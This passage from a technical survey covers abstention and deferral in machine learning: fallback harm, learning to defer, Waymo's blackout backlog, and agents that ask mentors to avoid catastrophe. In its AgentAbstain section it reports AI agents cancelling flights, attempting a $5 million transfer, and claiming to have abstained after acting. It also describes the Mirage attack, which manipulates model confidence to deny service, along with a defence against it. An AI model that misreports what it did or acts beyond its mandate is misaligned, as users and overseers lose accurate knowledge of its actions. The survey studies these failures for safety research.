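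Running Rejectron separately at each step would work, but the errors could add up over the steps. To keep the total low, the number of demonstrations would have to grow with the square of the number of steps. Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, treats each episode as a whole. For policies that don't choose actions at random, it works as follows:

1. Keep every policy that matches the expert's action at every step of every demonstration, and choose one of them as the base policy.
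2. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of the other remaining policies as validators.
3. In use, follow the base policy while all validators would choose the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The expert's policy is among those that remain, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. The validators therefore have to disagree with the base policy no later than the expert would, whichever remaining policy the expert follows. A small set of validators is enough. Suppose the expert's policy is a random draw from some distribution over the remaining policies, and the learner draws *K* validators from the same distribution. All *K* + 1 policies are interchangeable, so in any recorded episode, the probability that the expert's policy disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(*K* + 1). The minimax theorem, a standard result from game theory,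 then shows that one way of drawing validators works about equally well against every remaining policy.

The guarantee does not depend on the number of steps in an episode, because each episode counts as a single success or failure. With a million possible policies, a 10% tolerance for late stops and a failure probability of 0.05, the algorithm uses at most 140 validators, and about 39,000 demonstrations guarantee that it stops in at most 10% of training episodes.

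Episode length can still matter indirectly. The bound on the learner's extra loss is proportional to the highest possible loss in an episode, which may grow with length. The number of possible policies also grows with length if each step has its own rule.

Policies that choose actions at random need more data, because two of them can differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing. For these policies, SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues proved that halving the permitted error can require eight times as many demonstrations, compared with four times for policies without randomness.

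A simplified version was tested on a simulated moon lander, with 30 demonstrations in calm conditions and 30 recordings in wind. With three validators and a suitable threshold, the lander almost never stopped in calm conditions but often did in wind. The expert took over after each stop, which brought the average cost below that of the learned policy alone.

SeqRejectron's main guarantee doesn't assume that anyone takes over. It limits the "stopped regret",

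$$E_{\text{learner}}\Big[\sum_{h<\tau} c_h\Big] - E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{h<\tau} c_h\Big],$$

where *c_h* is the cost of step *h* and τ is the step at which the stopping rule ends the episode. Both sums include only the steps before the stop, so a policy that stops at the very first step has zero regret. Goel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car that learned to drive on dry roads and pulls over safely when it meets a blizzard. But pulling over on ice is itself a difficult manoeuvre, and its cost is not in either sum. If the car simply stopped steering at full speed, its stopped regret would be the same.

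## What happens after the model abstains

Stopped regret does not count the losses from stopping, and certificates do not cover what happens to the inputs a model rejects. A person or another system still has to handle those inputs, and leaving them unhandled also causes losses.

### Harm from answers and harm from the fallback

Suppose each wrong answer does one unit of harm, and write *h* for the average harm per rejected input, whatever the fallback does with it. With coverage φ and selective risk *r*,

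$$\text{expected harm} = \varphi r + (1-\varphi)h.$$

The joint error is φ*r*, and a certificate keeps it low by limiting *r*. The certificate doesn't limit *h*, because the calibration set doesn't record what the fallback would do.

If the character reader answers only for crisp and faded characters, its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 3%. The table shows the total harm per 100 characters for different ways of handling the smudged and damaged ones.

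| Who handles the other half | Harm from answers | Harm from the fallback | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk who misreads 2% of them | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A clerk who misreads 20% of them | 1.5 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Nobody, if an unread character is as bad as a misread one | 1.5 | 50 | 51.5 |

The certificate is the same in all three cases. If the machine had read every character, total error would have been 16.5, because it misreads 30% of the smudged and damaged characters. Abstaining therefore reduces total error only if the clerk misreads fewer than 30% of those characters. If nobody takes over, abstaining is better than guessing only if an unread character does less than 30% as much harm as a misread one.

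Chow's penalty for abstaining corresponds to *h*, assumed to be the same for every input. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores abstention differently, for rules that decide which patients to treat. A rule that abstains gets the average of the outcomes with and without treatment, as if a coin flip had decided, plus a fixed bonus *p*. If 60% of a group of patients would recover with treatment and 50% without, abstaining scores 55% plus *p*, which is better than treating them when *p* is above 5 percentage points.

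The bonus also makes learning faster. With *n* patients in the data, the gap to the best rule that always decides shrinks roughly as 1/(*pn*), compared with 1/√*n* without the bonus. But this result is only meaningful if the fallback does better than a coin flip by *p*. Suppose treatment would cure 90% of some patients, 50% would recover without it, and abstaining in practice leaves them untreated. The formula counts each abstention as a recovery rate of 70% plus *p*, but only 50% of these patients recover.

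### What a fallback needs

The fallback may be a human expert, a stronger model, a default action such as braking, or no answer at all. Its performance on the inputs the model rejects, which are mostly the hard ones, matters more than its average performance. It also has to respond in time, handle many requests at once, and not fail for the same reasons as the model.

| Fallback | Performance to measure | Time and capacity | Failures shared with the model |
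| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert | Accuracy on rejected cases, under working conditions | Waiting time, and the number of cases that can arrive together | People may find the same inputs hard |
| Stronger model | Error rate on rejected cases, and what follows if it abstains too | Usually fast, but one outage can stop it for every input | Similar training data can lead to the same mistakes |
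| Default action | Harm in each situation that can trigger it | What happens if many systems take it at once | It may need the sensor or connection that has just failed |
| Silence | Harm from leaving the input unanswered | How long it takes someone to notice | The user may not know that anything is missing |

A team can often bound the fallback's error rate with the same statistics it uses for the model. If a clerk misreads 8 of 400 randomly chosen rejected characters, the exact binomial upper bound on the clerk's error rate is about 3.6% at δ = 0.05. The bound holds only if the clerk works in the same way, and at the same pace, as in the test.

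### How accurate people are on rejected cases

Simulations of selective prediction often assume that people are as accurate on the cases a model rejects as they would be without the model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Many of these pictures contain no animal. A model filtered out the empty ones and deferred about 1% of all pictures to people. On the data used to set up the system, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%.

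The researchers then showed deferred pictures to 198 people recruited online. They chose the pictures so that the model was right on exactly half, and random guessing would also have scored 50%. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, or 61.9% when a message told them that the model had deferred. They also did worse on the pictures the model had misclassified, even without seeing its prediction, scoring 50.5% on those and 66.3% on the ones it had classified correctly. Their score on the misclassified pictures was 41.9% when they saw the model's wrong prediction and weren't told that it had deferred.

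The online participants were probably less skilled than the volunteers behind the 96.1%, so the difficulty of the pictures may not explain the whole drop. The model was right on 57.7% of the pictures it deferred. For that mix of pictures the model got right and wrong, the participants' scores imply an accuracy of about 60%. The whole system's error rate would then be about 2.6%, almost the same as without deferral. With the usual human accuracy of 96%, it would be about 2.2%.

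Abstention can also change which mistakes people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients described in a survey. The patients had trouble breathing because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these. A model predicted each condition separately. For one group of clinicians, the survey replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows treatment decisions for conditions where the model's prediction was wrong or hidden.

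| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. The difference in accuracy between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The clinicians may have taken the model's abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

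In the experiment, the cases without a model always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. But the selection function was unrealistically good, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would hide fewer of the wrong predictions and more of the right ones.

### Learning to defer

If the expert's accuracy varies from case to case, the model should consider it when deciding whether to abstain. This is the idea behind learning to defer, which minimises the errors of the model and expert together. Let *M* be the expert's answer. The quantity to minimise is

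$$\Pr(g(X)=1 \text{ and } f(X)\neq Y) + \Pr(g(X)=0 \text{ and } M\neq Y),$$

which is joint error plus the expert's errors on rejected inputs. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard solution. The model predicts the likeliest class, and the system defers when the expert's chance of being right on this input is at least as high as the model's. This is Chow's rule with the expert's chance of error in place of a fixed penalty.

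This result can look strange to someone used to confidence thresholds, because the machine may keep some characters that it misreads more often than those it passes to a clerk. Suppose crisp, faded, smudged and damaged characters are equally common. The clerk misreads 2%, 3%, 25% and 30% of them, respectively, and the machine misreads 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%. Total error is lowest, at 13.5%, when the machine reads the crisp and smudged characters and the clerk reads the rest. The best confidence threshold gives the clerk only the damaged characters, and total error is 14%. But the machine's selective risk is 10.5% under the first arrangement and 8.7% under the threshold, so a 9% ceiling on selective risk would rule out the arrangement with fewer errors overall.

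Learning such a rule requires the expert's answers on the training examples. In the most common method, the network has one output for each class and another for deferring. Training raises the output for the correct class on every example, and raises the deferral output on examples that the expert got right. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, describe the aim as a classifier that complements the human, and judge it by the combined error rate of human and classifier. Such a classifier may be worse on its own, because it can neglect cases that the expert handles well.

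The expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly identified 83% of healthy mammograms as healthy in the early morning, but 72% in the late morning. Even in a simple image-labelling task, nine people who had passed attention checks became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions. Mou and colleagues therefore trained a network that also receives the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. It beat standard learning to defer on three tasks, though with simulated experts. In use, this record would include only cases that the system deferred and someone later checked, so the system may not detect that an expert has recovered after a break.

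### When experts have a queue

An expert who is accurate may still be busy. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model that can send questions to a queue of limited length. Every question in the queue adds to the cost for as long as it waits. The best policy defers a question when the model's chance of being right is below

$$1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e},$$

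where *c_e* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M(b)* is the cost of adding a question when *b* are already waiting. This cost includes the expert's review and the extra delay for later questions. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10. If adding a question costs 2 when the queue is empty, the system defers whenever the model's chance of being right is below 80%. If adding one costs 6 when the queue is long, it defers only below 40%. When the queue is full it can't defer at all, so the model has to answer however unreliable it is.

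A certificate for a fixed threshold doesn't cover such a system, because selective risk rises as the queue grows. Total waiting time also grows faster than the queue. If an expert finishes a question every two minutes on average and no new ones arrive, the questions' waits add up to 110 minutes for a queue of 10 and 420 minutes for a queue of 20.

In the setting Saketos and colleagues study, the system must also learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It receives the correct answer to a question only if it deferred that question, and only after an expert has answered it. If early results happen to be good, the system may overestimate the model's accuracy, stop deferring, and never get the data to correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower bound on accuracy until it has enough expert reviews. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue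 into account was essential whenever experts could not keep up. Their setup assumes that experts always answer correctly, so it leaves out the shared failures that Bondi and colleagues measured.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would first ask a remote worker to confirm that it could go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote worker gives advice but does not take control of the car.

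According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the blackout. By evening, they were encountering many more dark signals and sending more requests than the remote workers could handle. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion in already crowded streets.

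*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes by Waymo cars. Some accounts say more than 1,500 cars stalled, but the same car can stop more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 times when people had to go out and retrieve a car. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

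The line that emergency services use to reach Waymo failed in the same way. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, which it did.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for a fleet of about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose each request takes one minute, so the operators can answer 70 a minute. If 80 arrive each minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a new request waits more than four minutes. If 60 arrived each minute, there would be no backlog. The actual rates are not public, and SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars.

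Staffing for the average number of abstentions is therefore not enough. On an ordinary day, requests are spread out because cars in different places abstain for different reasons, but a blackout makes many cars abstain for the same reason at the same time. It also slows traffic, so each stopped car does more harm. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars.

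Waymo responded partly by making its cars abstain less. It described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment, and gave the cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the load on remote workers but may increase errors by the cars. According to KQED, Waymo said the 7,000 crossings took place without incident. If the crossings were independent, this would put the incident rate below about 1 in 2,300 at δ = 0.05. But remote workers had approved some of the crossings, so the figure doesn't show how safe the cars would be in those situations without asking.

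Waymo also changed its emergency procedures and said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. From July 2026, a California law requires operators of driverless cars to connect emergency workers to a human within 30 seconds. That month, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the Independence Day fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

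### A fast answer that was wrong

A remote worker can also answer promptly and be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

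The car had behaved safely up to that point. It had stopped and sent the right query about an input it was unsure of. The fallback then turned a correct stop into a traffic violation. An evaluation of the car's selective prediction would count this as a successful abstention, because the car itself gave no wrong answer. The investigation is still open, and the explanation for the worker's mistake may change what can be concluded from the case.

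### Minimal risk conditions

SAE International's J3016 standard, which sorts automated driving systems into levels, defines terms for what should happen when a car can't continue. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4. According to the NTSB's summary of the standard, a system at that level is expected to handle failures and stop safely by itself, without a driver having to take over. The standard calls the state the car should reach a "minimal risk condition". The definition of a Level 4 system therefore includes the fallback, whereas the definition of a selective classifier doesn't cover what happens after it abstains.

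The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the definition should set a minimum level of safety for the final state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in an active traffic lane while it waits for help, in a way that a human driver would not. On his reading, a car that asks for help qualifies as Level 4 only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits.

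A minimum standard for each car would not have been enough in San Francisco, because the harm also depended on how many cars stopped and where. Some robotaxis blocked others, so workers may have had to free them in a particular order. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and cars that block roads. Smith also points out that a power cut can take down the wireless network, which leaves a car unable to ask for help. A safe default action therefore has to work even when the network or another system has failed.

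### Agents that stop too late

A classifier abstains before it has acted, but an AI agent that books flights or sends payments can get halfway through a task before it finds a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline the other, and the two differ in a single detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two contradictory records. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

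The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have completed, but abstained correctly on only 59% of those they should have declined. The table shows what happened on the tasks that called for abstention. Newer models have since been released, so the kinds of failure are probably more informative than the exact rates.

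| Outcome | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent declined or asked for clarification, and took no critical action | 59.9% |
| The agent completed the task anyway | 19.7% |
| The agent stopped without saying that it had declined | 17.8% |
| The agent acted, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare, but it is the most dangerous because the user believes nothing has happened. In one task, seven models left a traveller without a flight by cancelling the old one before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

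Silent stops do less damage, but the user may assume that the agent has finished or is still working, and so not take over. The agent therefore has to abstain early enough and tell someone that it has. More information alone would not have prevented most failures. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failed runs continued after a tool had given the relevant warning. The models were also no more careful when an action would change the environment than when they only had to write a report.

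An agent should therefore decide whether to abstain before it takes the first step that can't be undone. For example, an agent that books travel could check that a replacement seat is available before it cancels the old one. Until it cancels, stopping wastes little more than the time already spent.

### When silence is enough

Many uses of selective prediction need no elaborate fallback. If a photo app doesn't recognise a face, it can leave the picture without a name, and the user can add one later if they want. Rejecting an input then does almost no harm, so a certificate covers nearly all the harm the system can do. Chow's fixed penalty also describes such cases reasonably well.

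The Serengeti pictures are similar. The filter would have reduced the number of pictures for people to check from about 109,000 a month to about 1,000, which would take at most about three hours. A picture can wait a week without harm. People's poor accuracy on the deferred pictures also matters little if the aim is to save time, because the whole system was about as accurate as the model alone.

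An existing practice can also serve as the fallback. Sawarni and colleagues apply their method to "safe policy improvement", where a hospital already has a treatment rule and wants to change it only where the data show a benefit. When the model abstains, patients get the same treatment as before, so the consequences are familiar. The hospital can use the new rule for some patients without finding a new expert for the rest.

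Certifying the model separately is also practical, because its developer often can't know who will use it or what fallback they will have. A user can measure their own fallback and add its harm to the model's. This works if the fallback performs the same whatever the model does. The evidence from clinicians and from San Francisco shows that it may not, because a message that the model has abstained can change what people decide, and more abstentions can mean longer waits for everyone. The threshold also determines which cases the fallback receives, so a user who changes the threshold has to measure the fallback again.

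Whether abstaining is harmless can also depend on scale. One car that waits a minute at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds can block traffic across a city. Waymo said its confirmation requests had worked well during smaller outages.

### The people whose cases the model rejects

Abstentions often burden people who did not choose the system. In San Francisco, the burden fell partly on firefighters and dispatchers, and Smith describes first responders as "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. A loan applicant may have to wait weeks or supply more documents. If a model abstains more often on one group, that group bears more of the burden even when every answer it receives is correct.

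*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that a model's owner can also deny people service on purpose, by manipulating the model's confidence while its accuracy stays high. The attack, called Mirage, trains the model to report low confidence on a chosen kind of input. Suppose a bank wants to avoid customers from one district. Its model predicts their repayments correctly 95% of the time but reports only 60% confidence, so all their applications go to a slow manual review, and the bank can blame the model's uncertainty. A certificate would not reveal the manipulation, because the model's remaining answers are as accurate as before.

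A calibration check can reveal that a bank is understating its model's confidence for applicants from one district, since predictions with a reported confidence of 60% should not be right 95% of the time. The proposed defence, Confidential Guardian, runs this check on a reference dataset and uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the bank prove the results come from its actual model without showing the model to the auditor. But the check can only detect the understated confidence if the reference data include enough applicants from the district. It also can't detect a bank that reports confidence honestly and then leaves the applications on which the model abstained unread.

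## Agents that ask a mentor or decline to act

A certificate limits the share of answers that are wrong, which is useful when someone can correct the mistakes one by one. It is much less informative about an agent that makes many decisions in a row. If each accepted decision has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A letter-sorting machine with that error rate would occasionally misroute a letter, but a surgical robot's first serious error may be irreparable.

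To keep the chance of any error in all 1,000 decisions at 1%, the risk per decision has to be about 0.001%. A team would need roughly 300,000 error-free calibration answers to certify this at δ = 0.05 with the exact binomial bound, and about 3 million for a run of 10,000 decisions. The calibration set may also be unrepresentative, because an agent's actions affect its later inputs, as when a car takes a wrong turn and ends up on different streets.

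When a single error can be catastrophic, the error bound must cover the agent's whole run. KWIK learning provides such a bound by allowing no errors, but this requires very many abstentions. More recent work allows a small total risk and studies how often the agent needs help to stay within it.

### The chance of surviving a run

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor names. The payoff of a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe here is any irreparable error, including a fatal medical mistake.

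The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is the product of the payoffs. Write *μ_t* for the payoff in round *t*, *x_t* for the input, *y_t* for the agent's action and *π^m* for the mentor's policy. The agent's regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

If the mentor would survive the run with probability 99% and the agent survives with probability 97%, the regret is 2 percentage points. The goal is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to shrink to zero as runs get longer. Standard theories of learning from a stream of inputs require only that the average regret per round shrinks, so an agent with an expected ten fatal errors in a million rounds does very well by that standard.

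The agent never observes the payoffs. People find out whether a disaster happened, but seldom how likely it was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

In other words, if *x′* is similar to *x*, the mentor's action for *x′* is almost as safe for *x* as the mentor's action for *x* itself. The constant *L* limits how quickly the difference in safety can grow as the inputs get further apart.

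### Why occasional questions can fail

Local generalization isn't enough to protect an agent if the rate at which it asks the mentor for help shrinks to zero. Plaut and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret of any such agent approaches 1, which means the agent almost certainly doesn't survive in a case where the mentor certainly would.

Suppose a run lasts a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 questions, and each input is a random number between 0 and 1. In rough outline, their construction divides this range into 10,000 equal sections and flips a coin for each to decide which of two actions is perfectly safe there. With *L* = 1, the other action's risk is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges, so it averages 1 in 40,000.

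The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

Local generalization restricts the adversary because narrower sections make each wrong action less risky. With as many sections as rounds, the agent would survive with a probability of at least e^(−L/2), or 61% for *L* = 1, even if it were always wrong. The adversary therefore needs many more sections than there are questions but far fewer than there are rounds, which is always possible in long runs if questions become rare. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds, but such an agent never becomes self-sufficient.

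### A rule for when to ask

The construction works only if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They give two versions of this assumption.

One version requires a finite VC dimension and "smooth" inputs, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform draw. An adversary can then influence the inputs but can't target the exact points where the agent is wrong. The other version lets the adversary choose every input but requires a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner if some policy in the class is always right and the learner sees the correct answer each time.

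For the printer that jams on sheets above an unknown thickness, the Littlestone dimension is 9 if there are 1,000 possible limits, because a good learner can rule out at least half of the remaining limits after each mistake. If the limit can be any number, the adversary can force mistakes forever, but the VC dimension is still 1, so an agent can learn the limit from smooth inputs.

Under either condition, the following algorithm brings both the regret and the share of questions to zero. It gives a weight to each policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it, and stores some of the mentor's answers. In each round it does the following:

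1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, then lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is close enough, take the action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and store the answer.

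Suppose a machine doses a drug according to a patient's kidney function, scored from 0 to 1, and "close enough" means within 0.03. A patient scores 0.60, and the drawn policy proposes a full dose. If the mentor once ordered a full dose at 0.62, the machine gives one, even if the mentor ordered a half dose at 0.59. With *L* = 0.1, this adds at most 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 percentage points, to the risk of the mentor's own choice. If the nearest full dose the mentor ordered was at 0.70, the machine asks the mentor.

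The proof bounds the total added risk by multiplying the number of mistakes by the most risk that one mistake can add. Random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the risk from each one. If constants and logarithms are ignored, an algorithm run for a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs and *L* = 1 asks at random in 10% of rounds and makes about 100 mistakes. Its distance limit is 0.0001, so each mistake adds at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, for a total of at most about 1%. Including the logarithms would multiply this bound by more than 100, so the example explains the mechanism but doesn't provide a usable guarantee for a run of that length.

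The bound on total risk is lower for longer runs, even though each extra round can only add risk, because the agent knows the length of the run in advance and chooses a stricter distance limit for a longer one. In a longer run, it asks more questions in total but in a smaller share of rounds. Within a single run, the random questions continue at the same rate until the end.

Local generalization is the assumption most open to doubt, because some risks change abruptly. A spot on an X-ray might become dangerous at exactly 3 mm, so that the right treatment for 2.9 mm is wrong for 3.1 mm. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the two cases would place them far apart, and that the agent only needs to measure distances in that description. This is a fair reply, but measuring those distances then becomes the difficult part. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because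 if every departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, the agent must never make a mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

### Heaven or Hell

In that model, the agent's only objective is to avoid catastrophe, and its regret compares the two policies on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the model to agents that must also earn a high reward and whose actions determine their next state. Some actions can't be undone, and nobody resets the agent after a failure.

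Their example of the difficulty is a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which before it acts, and it can't undo its choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help or prior knowledge.

Many theories avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can always recover, or that someone resets it regularly. Others compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent in Hell has zero regret by that measure, since no action there would do better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is *T* − 1, almost the maximum.

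The same algorithm works here, with slightly different settings. Local generalization now applies to transitions: the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. Suppose the agent's total extra risk, added up over the whole run, is at most *R* in the earlier model. The agent's chance of being in any given set of states then differs from the mentor's by at most about *R* at every step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the states it reaches cost it at most *R* per step. Its choice of actions in those states costs at most another *R* in total, which gives

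$$\text{regret} \le (T+1)\,R.$$

If *R* is 1% over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 100 units of reward out of a possible 10,000. As *R* shrinks with longer runs, the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

The proof also shows that adding the distance rule makes any learning algorithm safe in this sense, provided the algorithm predicts the mentor's actions well enough while asking few questions.

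Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, already proved a regret bound for an agent that asks for help to avoid traps. The bound covers a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states, so the agent could in principle ask about every state. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one, Kosoy's agent eventually approaches the best possible reward, which is a stronger result than the newer theorem, which guarantees only a reward close to the mentor's.

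Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but their result depends strongly on dimension. If *n* numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Divided by *T*, each is proportional to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), apart from constants and logarithms. The table shows how long a run must be for that factor to fall to 10% and 1%.

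| Dimensions | Steps for 10% | Steps for 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 1 million | 10¹² |
| 5 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, an agent taking a million steps per second would need over 300 million years to reach the 10% column. The bound is this weak because the agent starts with no data and has to cover the space with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that earlier demonstrations could improve the bound considerably. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists.

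### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

An older line of work uses Bayesian beliefs instead of distances. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, and updates their probabilities as it observes the results.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem that explains why such an agent needs a mentor. It concerns agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. These agents have to keep trying everything, so with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can't destroy itself. The theorem assumes only that the agent can't get near-maximal reward forever.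 The paper proposes an alternative agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to ask the mentor when it expects to learn more.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own actions more cautious. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β, for example 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across these models.

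To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the reward of following that mentor in that world. It asks when that reward exceeds its worst-case estimate for its own plan by more than a random margin, or when the worst-case estimate is zero. So it is likely to ask when its plausible world-models differ so much that the mentor might do far better than its own cautious plan.

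Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance of asking goes to zero and that the agent's prospects become at least as good as the mentor's would be from the same position. Their main safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes *E* for the first time, at any point in its life. Here *w(μ)* is the prior probability of the true world-model, and *c_E* is explained by the proof, which uses a twin of the true world. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until *E* happens, and then gives zero reward forever. While *E* has not happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction *c_E* of the true world's probability. If β is high enough to include the twin, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers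 any plan with a positive worst-case value, and asks the mentor if there is none.

The designers don't have to define the accident, or even think of it, for the guarantee to hold. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the true world has a prior probability of 0.1% and its twin has a hundredth of that, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. More complicated events have less probable twins and need a β even closer to 1, so no single setting covers every possible accident. The theorem also applies equally to disasters and to unprecedented events that people would welcome.

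Nobody can compute these beliefs for a realistic list of worlds, and the true world has to be on the list. The reward guarantee holds only in the limit, and it compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in Hell would count as a success. The safety theorem does cover the agent's whole lifetime.
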